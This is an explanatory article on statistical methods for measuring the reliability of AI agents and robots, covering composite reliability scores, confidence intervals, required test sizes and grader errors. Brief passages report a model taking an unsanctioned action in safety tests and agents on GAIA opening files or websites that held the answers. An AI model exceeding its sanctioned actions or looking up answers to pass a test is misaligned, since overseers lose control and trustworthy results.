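Halving the failure rate on any one type of invoice raises the geometric mean by the same 26%, whether that prevents 50 failures per 1,000 invoices or half a failure. The geometric mean is therefore useful for tracking proportional progress across very different conditions. It also helps when conditions are measured in different units. Suppose one robot goes 1 hour between failures while patrolling and 10 picks between failures while sorting, and another goes 2 hours and 5 picks. Their arithmetic means are 5.5 and 3.5, so the first robot ranks higher. If patrol time is measured in minutes, the means are 35 and 62.5, so the second ranks higher. The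 two robots' geometric means are equal to each other in either unit.

But a geometric mean doesn't predict the number of failures. A's value of 100 would mean 30 failures in 3,000 invoices, but there are actually 111. B's value of 33 correctly gives 90, because B is equally reliable on all three types. The more uneven a system's results are, the more its geometric mean overstates its reliability.

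Both kinds of mean can become unusable when a system has no failures in one condition. If A had made no mistakes on typed invoices, its MTBF there would be infinite, and so would both means, but its overall MTBF would still be 27 runs.

### Jobs that need every condition to succeed

If a customer's file contains one invoice of each type and a single mistake ruins the whole file, the relevant figure is the product of the success rates. This is 89% for A (0.999 × 0.99 × 0.90) and 91% for B (0.97³).

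Multiplying assumes that failures on the three invoices are independent. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, warn against assuming this for groups of agents, citing experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together. If mistakes cluster in the same files, more files will be free of mistakes than multiplying predicts. At most, A could get 90% of files right and B 97%, because the share of files that are right can't exceed the accuracy on the hardest invoice.

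### The worst condition

The worst-condition score suits a user who can't choose the conditions or who must give every group of customers decent service. If a phone system correctly recognizes speech in one regional accent 90% of the time and in others 99.9% of the time, the high average doesn't help callers with the first accent.

This rule ignores everything except the lowest result. A system with 100%, 100% and 96.9% would lose to B despite making about a third as many mistakes. The rule also penalises thorough testing. Suppose a system really succeeds 97% of the time under each of ten conditions, and the tester makes 100 runs under each. There is a 57% chance that at least one condition will show 94% or less by luck alone. A system tested under only three conditions has fewer chances of getting a low score by luck, so worst-condition scores are comparable only when the systems faced the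 same conditions with similar numbers of runs.

### Ranks and win rates

Some leaderboards rank the systems under each condition and then average the ranks. A comes first on typed and scanned invoices and second on handwritten ones, so its average rank is 1.33 and B's is 1.67. If A failed on every handwritten invoice, its average rank would still be 1.33.

Adding other systems to the comparison can also reverse the order. Suppose B's developer adds two older versions of B, which succeed on 95% and 94% of invoices of every type. A now comes fourth on handwritten invoices, and its average rank worsens to 2. B's average stays at 1.67, so B overtakes A although neither agent has changed.

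Splitting a condition has a similar effect. If the tester divides handwritten invoices into neat and messy ones, and B wins on both, A's 2–1 lead in conditions won becomes a 2–2 tie. An average success rate wouldn't change, as long as each category kept its share of the runs.

"Win rate" can also mean the share of individual invoices on which one agent succeeds and the other fails. If their failures are independent, A wins on 2.9% of invoices, B wins on 3.6%, and they tie on the rest. The difference of 0.7 points equals the gap in their average success. B therefore has the higher win rate by invoice, even though A has the higher win rate by condition.

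Ranks are most useful when the metrics have no common scale, or when one extreme result on a faulty test would otherwise dominate the combined figure. The invoice results have a common scale, so ranking them only loses information.

### One score from twelve metrics

In the invoice example, all the results are success rates, and each is weighted by that invoice type's share of the total. A composite score combines different metrics, so someone has to decide how much weight to give each one.

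Rabanser and colleagues give an unusually detailed example of a composite score for agents. The final version of their study, which appeared at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released over about two years. They used two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require an agent to browse the web, read files and reason over several steps. The other is the customer-service benchmark τ-bench, from which they used 26 airline tasks and dropped 24 others in which earlier researchers had found errors.

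Each agent attempted every task five times under normal conditions. The researchers then changed the conditions. GPT-4o reworded each task five times, adding typos and abbreviations like those of real users. One program made tool calls fail at random, and another changed data formats, for instance from 14:00 to 2:00 PM. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100, and GPT-4o checked the log for broken rules.

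| Dimension | Metric | What it measures | Weight in overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail | 1/9 |
| | Action types | Whether runs use the same mix of actions | 1/18 |
| | Action order | Whether runs take the actions in the same order | 1/18 |
| | Resources | Whether cost, time and number of calls stay stable | 1/9 |
| Predictability | Brier score | 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and result | 1/3 |
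| | Calibration | Whether 80% confidence means 80% success | 0 |
| | Discrimination | Whether confidence is higher on successes than on failures | 0 |
| Robustness | Faults | Success with failing tools, divided by normal success | 1/9 |
| | Environment | Success with changed formats, divided by normal success | 1/9 |
| | Wording | Success with reworded tasks, divided by normal success | 1/9 |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks without a broken rule | 0 |
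| | Harm | How mild the violations are | 0 |

The overall score is

(consistency + predictability + robustness)/3.

Calibration and discrimination have no separate weight because the Brier score already reflects both. That leaves the Brier score with three times the weight of outcome consistency.

Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* gives current values for all 15 agents, averaged over two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. This average can obscure differences between benchmarks. For example, the university's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 gives 0.79 on GAIA and 0.89 on τ-bench, for an overall score of 0.84. The average also weights the benchmarks equally, although GAIA has 165 tasks and τ-bench has 26, so each τ-bench task counts more than six times as much as a GAIA task.

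### Reliability improved less than accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues found that accuracy, their term for the average success rate, rose steadily over the two years while overall reliability improved only slightly. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Princeton University reports that the newer models GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors.

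The dimensions developed quite differently. Agents often failed tasks they had solved in another run, and smaller models were frequently at least as consistent as larger ones. Agents chose similar types of action from run to run but varied the order. Their costs also varied a lot, especially on GAIA.

Most agents coped well with tool faults and changed formats, but rewording the task lowered some agents' success considerably. Recent models were better calibrated. Their ability to predict which tasks they would solve improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where it got worse for some of the newest models. Recent models also broke fewer rules. The most common violations were incorrect charges and refunds.

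The high scores for handling tool faults are weaker evidence than they look. The published pseudocode makes 20% of tool calls fail, but retries each failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of recovery. All three retries would fail for only 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 10.5% of the faults. If the experiments used this code, the agents had to handle an error in only about 2% of calls.

The difference in progress between accuracy and reliability also depends partly on their scales. Across the 15 agents, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, while overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. But every agent scored at least 0.84 for robustness and 0.69 for consistency, so there was less room to improve. Reliability still varies less than accuracy when both are measured by distance from a perfect score, but the contrast is much smaller. The most accurate agent's failure rate is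 about a quarter of the least accurate agent's, and the most reliable agent's distance from a perfect score is about two-fifths of the least reliable agent's (0.13 against 0.31).

### Testing the metrics on simple cases

An agent's outcome consistency on one task is

(2p̂ − 1)²,

where p̂ is its observed success rate on that task.

| Successes in five runs | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|
| 0 or 5 | 1.00 |
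| 1 or 4 | 0.36 |
| 2 or 3 | 0.04 |

An agent that always fails therefore gets a perfect score for outcome consistency. Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for GAIA lists a real agent that comes close to this, with an accuracy of 12.9% and an outcome consistency of 0.84. The most accurate agent, which solves 79.2% of tasks, has the same outcome consistency.

The metric can also fall when an agent improves. If an agent goes from no successes in five runs of a task to two, its consistency on that task falls from 1 to 0.04. This is a serious problem for anyone who uses consistency to argue that agents aren't getting more reliable, because an agent that starts to solve hard tasks will usually solve them only sometimes at first. By contrast, pass^k never falls when an agent's success rate on a task rises.

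An agent that succeeds at random half the time should score 0, but its expected score with five runs is 0.2. This is the average of the scores in the table, weighted by their probabilities: 0.0625 × 1 (all five runs agree) + 0.3125 × 0.36 (four agree) + 0.625 × 0.04 (three agree) = 0.2. With ten runs, the expected score is 0.1, so testers who use different numbers of runs will, on average, get different scores for the same agent.

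For five runs, the correction is (5s − 1)/4, where s is the observed score. It lowers GPT-5.5's outcome consistency on GAIA from 0.60 to 0.50. A score of 0.50 means that two runs of the same task have the same result about 75% of the time. Princeton University says its formula deliberately describes the observed runs rather than estimating the agent's long-run behaviour. That is a legitimate choice, but a buyer usually cares about future runs.

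This formula corrects an earlier version that gave 0 to every task without a unanimous result, so four successes out of five scored no better than three. Four readers independently pointed out the mistake. Princeton University's *Methodology* page still gives the old formula, so anyone reproducing the scores should use the one in the final paper.

Robustness has a different problem, which is that two agents can have the same score even if their failures rise by very different proportions. If rewording the tasks cuts an agent's success rate from 99% to 95%, its robustness is 95/99 = 0.96, although its failures have risen fivefold. An agent that drops from 25% to 24% also scores 0.96, but its failures have risen by only about 1%.

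The ratio can also rank agents in an order that few users would want. On Princeton University's *Robustness on τ-bench (airline, clean)* page, an agent with 44.6% accuracy scores 0.98, ahead of one with 83.1% accuracy that scores 0.94. The second agent's lowest ratio is 0.93, so it still solves about 77% of tasks under the changes that lower its accuracy most. Publishing the success rates before and after each change would let readers see how many tasks each agent solves.

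Using the Brier score makes a measure that was supposed to be separate from accuracy depend on it. An agent that always claims to be 100% confident gets a Brier score equal to its accuracy, so it scores 0.80 if it solves 80% of tasks and 0.30 if it solves 30%, even though its confidence is equally uninformative in both cases. Across the 15 agents, the correlation with accuracy is about 0.93 for predictability, 0.54 for consistency, 0.31 for robustness and 0.92 for the overall score. Some of the modest rise in reliability may therefore reflect the rise in accuracy.

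### Why separate reliability from accuracy?

Rabanser and colleagues argue that two agents with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways, as the predictable and erratic agents did in the earlier example of repeated runs. The predictable agent's failures are also easier for its developer to investigate, because they always occur on the same tasks. The researchers took their four dimensions from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where regulators don't accept a good average as proof of safety.

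The tracker supports this argument. Three agents with almost the same accuracy have clearly different profiles.

| Accuracy | Consistency | Predictability | Robustness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50.3% | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| 49.9% | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.93 | 0.77 |
| 52.8% | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.73 |

The third agent solves slightly more tasks than the others, but it is the least robust to changed conditions and its stated confidence matches its results least closely. A company whose customers phrase their requests in many ways would probably prefer the first agent.

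The researchers argue that reliability still matters as agents become more accurate, because current agents are far from perfect and benchmarks keep getting harder. They accept that a perfectly accurate agent would also be perfectly consistent, and that it could be perfectly calibrated by always claiming certainty. In their post about the study, they describe accuracy as the rate of failures and reliability as their nature. For autonomous agents in high-stakes settings, they think the nature of failures would stop mattering only at an accuracy of three to five nines (99.9% to 99.999%), and they doubt that agents based on language models are on track to get there.

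The reply is convincing, but it could be stronger on robustness. An agent that solves 99.9% of tasks in a fixed test must be highly consistent on that test, but it could still fail badly when someone rewords the tasks. It could also break a rule while completing a task, so even perfect accuracy would not make the safety metrics redundant.

Another objection is that reliability isn't always desirable. A brainstorming tool that produced the same ideas every time would be consistent but not very useful. Taking different routes to a solution can also help an agent get around obstacles. The researchers agree, and suggest that users leave out or reweight any metric that doesn't fit their purpose.

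### Why leave safety out of the average?

The researchers report safety separately because averaging it with the other scores could hide rare disasters. All 15 agents they tested score higher on safety than on overall reliability, so adding safety as an equal fourth part of the overall score would raise it for every agent. The least accurate agent's overall score would rise from 0.69 to 0.71, even though it breaks a rule in about a third of its tasks.

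The safety scores are also more lenient than their labels suggest. GPT-4o rates the severity of each error from 0 to 10, and its instructions describe 6 to 8 as high, with exposure of personal information as an example. But the researchers treat ratings above 5.5 and up to 8 as medium when they convert them into weights, which halves the weight of these errors.

### Limits of the study

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their two benchmarks cover only a small part of what agents do, that they used one scaffold per benchmark, and that a language model judging safety has reliability problems of its own. They also call their choice of metrics and weights subjective, though they settled on the metrics before running the experiments so that the results couldn't influence the choice.

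Setting the temperature to zero removes one source of variation, so the agents may be less consistent in ordinary use. Models that reason at length before answering don't have this setting, and the researchers left them at their defaults. Differences in consistency between these models and the others may therefore be partly due to the settings.

Princeton University researchers also found that agents on GAIA could open a file containing the correct answer or find the answers on public websites. An agent that looked up the answer every time would appear accurate, consistent and robust. The researchers closed these routes before the final experiments, so results from the earlier version of the study are not directly comparable with the final ones.

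### Choosing weights or setting minimums

A reviewer on PREreview, a site for public reviews of preprints, objected that the study uses equal weights without explaining how users should choose their own. A bank might care far more about harmful errors than about variable running costs, while a research assistant's users might have the opposite priorities. The reviewer also warned that the score might count the same quality twice if some metrics rise and fall together.

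Small changes in the weights can change the ranking near the top of the tracker. The leading agent scores 0.82 for consistency, 0.84 for predictability and 0.94 for robustness, and the next one scores 0.84, 0.80 and 0.95. With equal weights, their averages are 0.867 and 0.863. If consistency counted for half and the others for a quarter each, the averages would be 0.855 and 0.858, and the order would reverse. A buyer shouldn't choose between these two agents by their overall scores.

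The composite score can also rank an agent above one that solves far more tasks. On GAIA, one agent with an accuracy of 25.7% has an overall reliability of 0.82, while GPT-5.5, with an accuracy of 62.8%, has 0.79. The less accurate agent scores higher only because it is more consistent (0.80 against 0.61). In an average run, it would solve about 42 of the 165 tasks, and GPT-5.5 would solve about 104.

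Setting a minimum for each dimension avoids having to choose weights, and the researchers suggest minimum levels of consistency and safety before an agent goes from a trial into full use. If a company required at least 0.80 for consistency, predictability and robustness, only the top two agents on the tracker would pass. GPT-5.5 would fail because its consistency is 0.72, despite its robustness of 0.96. The company would also need to set a minimum success rate, because an agent that reliably fails can still meet the minimum for consistency.

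## How much evidence does a reliability figure need?

A company that sets a minimum success rate of 99.9% also has to decide how many runs would show that an agent meets it. One failure in 1,000 runs gives a measured rate of 99.9%, but an agent whose true failure rate is one in 200 would do at least that well about 4% of the time. The number of failures matters more than the number of runs when estimating a failure rate, so a test with only one failure provides less evidence than 1,000 runs might seem to.

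### The number of failures sets the precision

If failures are rare and independent, the number of failures varies from test to test by roughly its square root. A count of 100 failures is typically off by about 10, or 10%, by chance. A count of 4 is typically off by about 2, or 50%, whether the 4 failures came from 400 runs or 400,000.

For small counts, an exact Poisson interval is better than this rule. Its lower end is the expected number of failures that would give a 2.5% chance of seeing at least as many failures as were observed. Its upper end is the expected number that would give a 2.5% chance of seeing no more than were observed. At least 95% of intervals calculated this way contain the true value. Dividing the exposure by each end gives an interval for the MTBF.

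| Failures observed | 95% interval for the expected number | True MTBF, as a multiple of the measured one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 to 5.6 | 0.18 to 40 |
| 4 | 1.1 to 10.2 | 0.39 to 3.7 |
| 10 | 4.8 to 18.4 | 0.54 to 2.1 |
| 20 | 12.2 to 30.9 | 0.65 to 1.6 |
| 100 | 81 to 122 | 0.82 to 1.2 |

The monitoring agents in the earlier example failed four times in 800 hours, for an MTBF of 200 hours. The interval runs from about 78 to 734 hours.

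Waymo's crash record shows how much precision can vary within the same 271.3 million miles, which all three rows below cover. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) gives the count for intersections, and the intervals come from the Poisson method.

| Injury crashes | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | 95% interval for Waymo's count | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
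| All | about 182 | about 1,023 | 157 to 210 | 79% to 85% |
| Between vehicles at intersections | 15 | 404 | 8 to 25 | 94% to 98% |
| Serious or fatal | about 3 | 58 | 0.6 to 8.8 | 85% to 99% |

Waymo's true rate of serious crashes could be anywhere from a fifth of the measured rate to nearly three times it, but even the highest figure would be well below the human benchmark. These intervals don't account for errors in the benchmark, which probably matter more than chance for injury crashes of all kinds.

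### Intervals for a success rate

The usual interval for a success rate is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the measured rate and n is the number of runs. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends it for language-model tests with many questions. It relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent results varies roughly along a bell curve. With few failures the curve fits badly, and the Wilson interval is safer:

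(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval.

| Successful runs | Usual interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 19 of 20 | 85.4% to 104.6% | 76.4% to 99.1% |
| 20 of 20 | 100% to 100% | 83.9% to 100% |
| 980 of 1,000 | 97.1% to 98.9% | 96.9% to 98.7% |
| 999 of 1,000 | 99.7% to 100.1% | 99.4% to 99.98% |

The third row shows the agent from the first example, which had 20 failures and an MTBF of 50 runs. Its Wilson interval corresponds to an MTBF between 33 and 77 runs.

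Miller's main critics, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), argue in *Position* against using the usual interval for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. They simulated tests of 3 to 100 questions with known success rates and counted how often each type of interval contained the true rate. With 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained it only 92.5% of the time, and it did worse on smaller tests. The Wilson interval performed well, as did a Bayesian interval that starts by treating every success rate as equally likely. Their main simulation favours the Bayesian method because it drew the true rates evenly between 0% and 100%, which matches that starting assumption. They found the Clopper–Pearson interval too wide.

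A threshold of a few hundred questions can still be too low for reliable systems. In the last row of the table, only one of 1,000 runs failed, so the usual formula gives an impossible upper limit of 100.1%.

### Tests without a failure

If an agent's failure rate is f, its chance of getting through n runs without a failure is (1 − f)ⁿ, or about e^(−nf). This falls to 5% when nf is about 3, so a tester who sees no failures in n runs can say, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 3/n. By this "rule of three", showing a success rate of 99% takes about 300 runs without a failure, and showing 99.9% takes about 3,000.

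The rule also helps when serious events are tested for in only a few runs. In the AISI tests, five models took no unsanctioned actions in a combined 44 runs. Even if all five had the same rate of unsanctioned actions, it could be as high as 7%, so these results don't show that they were safer than GPT-5.6 Sol, which took unsanctioned action in one of its 35 runs.

A test that allows no failures is hard to pass. An agent with a true success rate of exactly 99.9% would complete 3,000 runs without a failure only 5% of the time. To have an 80% chance of passing, it would have to fail only once in about 13,400 runs, which is about one-thirteenth of the target failure rate. A longer test that allows some failures is fairer to good agents. If the test allows up to ten failures in 17,000 runs, the tester can draw the same conclusion from a pass, and an agent with about half the target failure rate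 would pass 80% of the time.

### 275 million miles

The best-known use of this arithmetic is in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation study by Kalra and Paddock of how far self-driving cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it causes no more than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, close to the American average at the time. This matches the rule of three, since 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million is about 275 million. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

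Fortune (2016) reported that the most experienced developer had logged about 1.3 million autonomous miles. Paddock said that even 10 million would not support statistical conclusions about safety. Waymo reached 271.3 million by the end of June 2026, and El Español reports that it adds about 50 million each quarter. At that pace, it passed 275 million in early July.

But those miles include at least one death. *Data*, a Tucson.com report on Waymo's record in Phoenix, describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist hit the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and died after another car struck him. The Waymo car may not have been at fault, but the human death rate includes crashes regardless of fault, so a fair comparison has to include this one. With one death, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles, which Waymo would reach in spring 2027 if no one else died.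 A second death would raise it to about 580 million.

Even then, the comparison would be between different kinds of road, and Waymo drove its miles with more than one version of its software. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* reports that the company doesn't yet have enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately.

Measuring a death rate takes far more driving than setting an upper limit on it. To estimate the rate to within 20% with 95% confidence, an analyst needs data that include about 96 deaths, because (1.96/0.2)² = 96. At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, that means 8.8 billion miles, or 44 years at Waymo's current pace. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not provide enough evidence before cars went on sale. Injury crashes provide evidence much faster, but a low injury rate is only indirect evidence about deaths, because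 a fleet could avoid most minor crashes and still have a rare fault that kills people.

### Telling two reliable systems apart

Comparing two systems requires more runs than putting a limit on one. A test's power is its chance of detecting a difference that really exists. For 80% power with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no difference, the number of independent runs per system is roughly

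n = 7.85 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))/(p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the true success rates.

| True success rates | Runs per system | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 60% | 385 | 192 and 154 |
| 90% and 95% | 430 | 43 and 22 |
| 99% and 99.5% | 4,700 | 47 and 23 |
| 99% and 99.9% | 1,060 | 11 and 1 |
| 99.9% and 99.95% | 47,000 | 47 and 24 |

In three of the rows, the better system fails half as often as the other. Detecting that difference takes about 45 failures from the worse system and 23 from the better one in each of these rows. Each extra nine of reliability makes failures ten times as rare, so the test has to be ten times as long. The figure of 1,060 runs is rough because the formula is unreliable when one system fails only once.

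Giving both systems the same tasks can reduce the number of tasks needed. In a comparison of 99% with 99.5%, the number falls from 4,700 to about 3,100 if half of the better system's failures are on tasks that the weaker system also fails, and to about 1,600 if all of them are. If the two systems' failures are unrelated, pairing saves almost no tasks. Miller calls the gain "free" because it needs no extra runs, and recommends that developers publish the paired difference, its standard error (the typical chance error) and the correlation between the two systems' scores.

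### Repeated runs and related tasks

A tester with 470 tasks can't get 4,700 independent runs by running each task ten times. Suppose the predictable and erratic agents from the earlier example each attempt 100 tasks ten times and succeed in 80% of runs. Treating each agent's results as 1,000 independent runs gives a standard error of 1.3 points. That is right for the erratic agent, which has the same chance of success on every task. The predictable agent gets the same result all ten times it attempts a task, so its test contains only 100 independent results and the standard error is 4 points.

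Miller recommends averaging the runs of each task first and then calculating the standard error from the task averages. The variance of the overall score is

(variance between tasks + average variance within tasks/K)/n,

where K is the number of runs per task and n is the number of tasks. More runs reduce only the second part. If the chance of success is spread evenly between 0% and 100% across tasks, going from one run per task to two cuts the variance by a third, six runs cut it by 56%, and no number of runs can cut it by more than two-thirds.

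Miller advises against trying to remove this noise by setting the model's temperature to zero, which makes the model nearly always pick the most probable next word. In his true-or-false example, this eliminates the variance within questions but triples the variance between them, from 1/12 to 1/4. A single run per question is then no more precise than before, and more runs no longer improve the precision.

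All of this assumes, as Miller does, that the tasks are a sample from a much larger pool. If a company runs the same 100 jobs every night and cares only about those jobs, the predictable agent's 80% is exact. The wider error applies to anyone who will give the agent new tasks.

Different tasks can also be related, for example if they ask about the same text or come from the same software project. Clustered standard errors allow for this:

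clustered error = √(ordinary error² + S/n²).

To calculate S, an analyst takes every ordered pair of different tasks from the same source, multiplies the two tasks' deviations from the average score, and adds up the products. If tasks from one source tend to succeed or fail together, S is positive and the error grows.

Miller calculated both errors for Anthropic models on three tests.

| Test | Questions | Sources | Ordinary error | Clustered error |
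|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 |
| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| MGSM (maths in several languages) | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 |

A threefold error means that DROP's 9,622 questions are only as informative as about 1,000 independent ones. On RACE-H, clustering hardly matters.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect by repeatedly drawing small tests from larger collections. On maths problems generated from templates, a small language model's score varied by 2.7 points between 100-problem tests built from 100 templates, and by 9.2 points between 100-problem tests built from ten. The standard formula for the increase in variance is 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of tasks per source and ρ is the correlation between tasks from the same source. Here ρ was about 0.74, because a model that solved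 one version of a problem usually solved the others.

Programming tasks from the same project were much less alike. On SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 tasks from 12 projects, ρ was typically about 0.03. Even so, 40 tasks from two projects gave only about as much information as 26 tasks chosen at random.

Clustered standard errors are less reliable on small tests, because they estimate the differences between sources from the sources in the test. Bowyer and colleagues found that clustered intervals were too narrow on small simulated tests. Qiu tried a related method that resamples whole sources. Its 95% intervals contained the true score 85% of the time with ten templates, 53% with two software projects and never with one project, because differences between projects can't be estimated from only one.

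Qiu's remedy is to widen the ordinary interval using ρ from earlier results on other tasks or systems. That brought coverage to between 93% and 98% in the tests with few sources. On SWE-bench Verified, the public results of ten earlier agents were enough. The remedy did not work for pass@16, where coverage fell as low as 76%, so it may not work for pass^k either.

### Stopping a test early

With an ordinary significance test, stopping as soon as one system is clearly ahead raises the risk of finding a difference that doesn't exist. If a tester checks the results at five equally spaced points and stops at the first significant difference, that risk rises from 5% to about 14%. Adding more runs after a disappointing result causes the same problem.

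*Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) presents STEP, a test that compares two robot policies. Robot trials are slow because someone has to reset the scene each time, so STEP lets the tester stop early if the results are clear enough. The tester first chooses a maximum number of trials and an acceptable risk of a false result, such as 5%. STEP spreads that risk evenly over the possible stopping points. For each point, it calculates how likely every pair of success counts would be if the policies were equally good, then marks as many pairs as it can without exceeding the risk allowed so far. If the actual counts match a marked pair, the tester can stop and name the better policy.

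| Comparison | Final success rates | Trials per policy before a verdict | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding a towel, after less or more training | 56% and 92% | 19 | 50 |
| Cleaning a spill, with unfamiliar or familiar objects | 28% and 80% | 8 | 50 |
| Carrot on a plate, two mixes of distracting objects | 59% and 68% | no verdict | 100 |
| Carrot on a plate, two policies | 68% and 76% | no verdict | 100 |
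| Stacking cubes, in simulation | 0% and 3% | 225 | 500 |

When the gap between two policies is wide, a high maximum number of trials delays the verdict only slightly. Raising the maximum from 50 to 500 moved the towel verdict from 19 to 23 trials and the spill verdict from 8 to 13. Early stopping can't make a small gap detectable in a few trials. For gaps of 8 or 9 points, as in the two carrot comparisons, an ordinary test would need roughly 350 to 500 trials per policy to detect the difference reliably, so 100 was probably too few for any method.

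Snyder and colleagues report that their test, STEP, needs up to 32% fewer trials than the best existing sequential tests. The cube-stacking result matches that figure, since the closest competing test needed 329 trials. In two other simulated tasks, a competing test needed slightly fewer trials than STEP.

STEP also assumes that trials are independent, but the towel test used five starting positions ten times each and the spill test used ten positions five times each. The verdicts are therefore stronger evidence about those positions than about towels and spills in general. Stopping early also makes the measured gap between the robots too wide on average, because a lucky streak makes an early stop more likely. STEP is a good way to choose between two robots, but estimating their success rates requires more trials after it reaches a verdict.

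### When the grader makes mistakes

More runs don't remove a grader's bias. If a grading program wrongly fails 1% of correct runs, an agent with a true failure rate f appears to fail at a rate of f + 0.01 × (1 − f).

| True MTBF in runs | Apparent MTBF |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 |
| 100 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 91 |
| 10,000 | 99 |
| No failures at all | 100 |

When the grader wrongly fails some successful runs, the agents with true MTBFs of 1,000 and 100 runs appear to differ by a factor of 1.8 instead of ten. Detecting the difference would then take about 3,000 runs per agent instead of 1,060. Wrongly passing failed runs distorts the comparison less. If the grader passes 20% of failed runs, both MTBFs look 25% longer and their ratio stays at ten.

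Subtracting the grader's error rate from the measured failure rate is risky because the error rate is uncertain. If the grader wrongly fails 0.8% of correct runs instead of 1%, the better agent's corrected failure rate triples, from 0.1% to 0.3%. Checking the apparent failures by hand is usually better. In 1,000 runs of each agent, the grader would mark about 11 of the better agent's runs and 20 of the other's as failures, and a person who read those 31 runs could find all the wrongly failed ones. Finding wrongly passed runs requires checking a separate sample of the apparent successes.

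Wrong answer keys produce similar errors, except that they affect the same tasks every time. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) looked for wrong keys in samples from 15 older benchmarks that many researchers considered solved. They gave every question to several models and inspected by hand every question that at least one model got wrong. They corrected wrong answers and removed ambiguous or contradictory questions. The table shows the average number of errors per model on four of the benchmarks, with the MTBF calculated from it.

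| Benchmark | Errors before cleaning | Errors after | MTBF before | MTBF after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (simple maths) | 18.8 of 300 | 4.3 of 273 | 16 questions | 63 questions |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 10.1 of 300 | 5.2 of 274 | 30 | 53 |
| SQuAD2.0 (reading) | 56.2 of 250 | 9.9 of 164 | 4.4 | 17 |
| Winograd (common sense) | 16.6 of 200 | 15.0 of 195 | 12 | 13 |

Flaws in the benchmark caused about three-quarters of the apparent failures on SVAMP, compared with a tenth on Winograd, so a single correction for all benchmarks would be wrong for most of them. The method misses any question on which every model agreed with a wrong answer key, so some errors probably remain.

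The failures that remained after the cleaning were often systematic. When asked which of two events happened second, three models named the first one more than 85% of the time. Researchers who had assumed that bad questions caused the last few percentage points of error would have missed this.

The models date from January 2025 or earlier, so their error counts don't describe current systems. Faulty tasks are still a problem in newer tests, including τ-bench, where the Princeton researchers had to drop nearly half of the airline tasks. As models improve, the same number of faulty tasks makes up a larger share of apparent failures.

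Vendrow and colleagues count a model as passing a benchmark only if it makes no errors, a stricter standard than most leaderboards use. But their cleaned benchmarks have between 100 and 274 questions. By the rule of three, a perfect score is compatible with a failure rate of up to 3% on the smallest benchmark and up to 1.1% on the largest. A perfect score on any of them would therefore not establish 99% reliability (two nines), even if the answer key had no errors.

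## What should a reliability report contain?

Readers can correct for an unusual mix of tasks or an unsuitable average only if the tester publishes the counts behind the headline figure. For two systems, those counts and the facts needed to interpret them usually fit on one page.

### The contents and their order

The report should start with the decision it will inform, because the tasks, metric and acceptable failure rate all depend on it. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a response to draft US testing guidance, points out that an agent with 90% accuracy may be good enough to assist a person but not to work alone.

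Next, the report should specify the exact system tested, listing the model and its version, the scaffold, the tools and the settings. It should also name the API provider, the company through which the testers accessed the model, because Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* identifies provider faults as the biggest source of evaluation errors. The report should give the benchmark's version too, since two teams can use the same name for different tests.

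A report should also give the dates of the runs, because the surroundings can change while the system stays the same. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2024) describes a shirt-folding robot that succeeded in 13 of 20 runs. After someone reorganised the lab, the same software failed in all 8 runs from the same starting positions.

The tester should define failure in writing before the first run. Three of the researchers in that study watched a robot pour ice into a sink, hesitate, then put the cup down and tip it over. Two called the run a failure and one called it a success. The researchers recommend that the person who designs the task write the definition and someone else judge the runs, because this makes gaps in the wording easier to notice.

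After the definition, the report should state the unit of exposure and whether any runs repeat the same task. The most important part comes next and is a table of runs and failures for every system under every condition. Percentages alone are not enough. In a pancake-flipping test, Kress-Gazit and colleagues recorded 15 successes in 18 runs for one robot policy and 11 in 17 for another. They estimated an 11% chance that the second policy was actually better. With ten times as many runs and the same percentages, that chance would have been close to zero.

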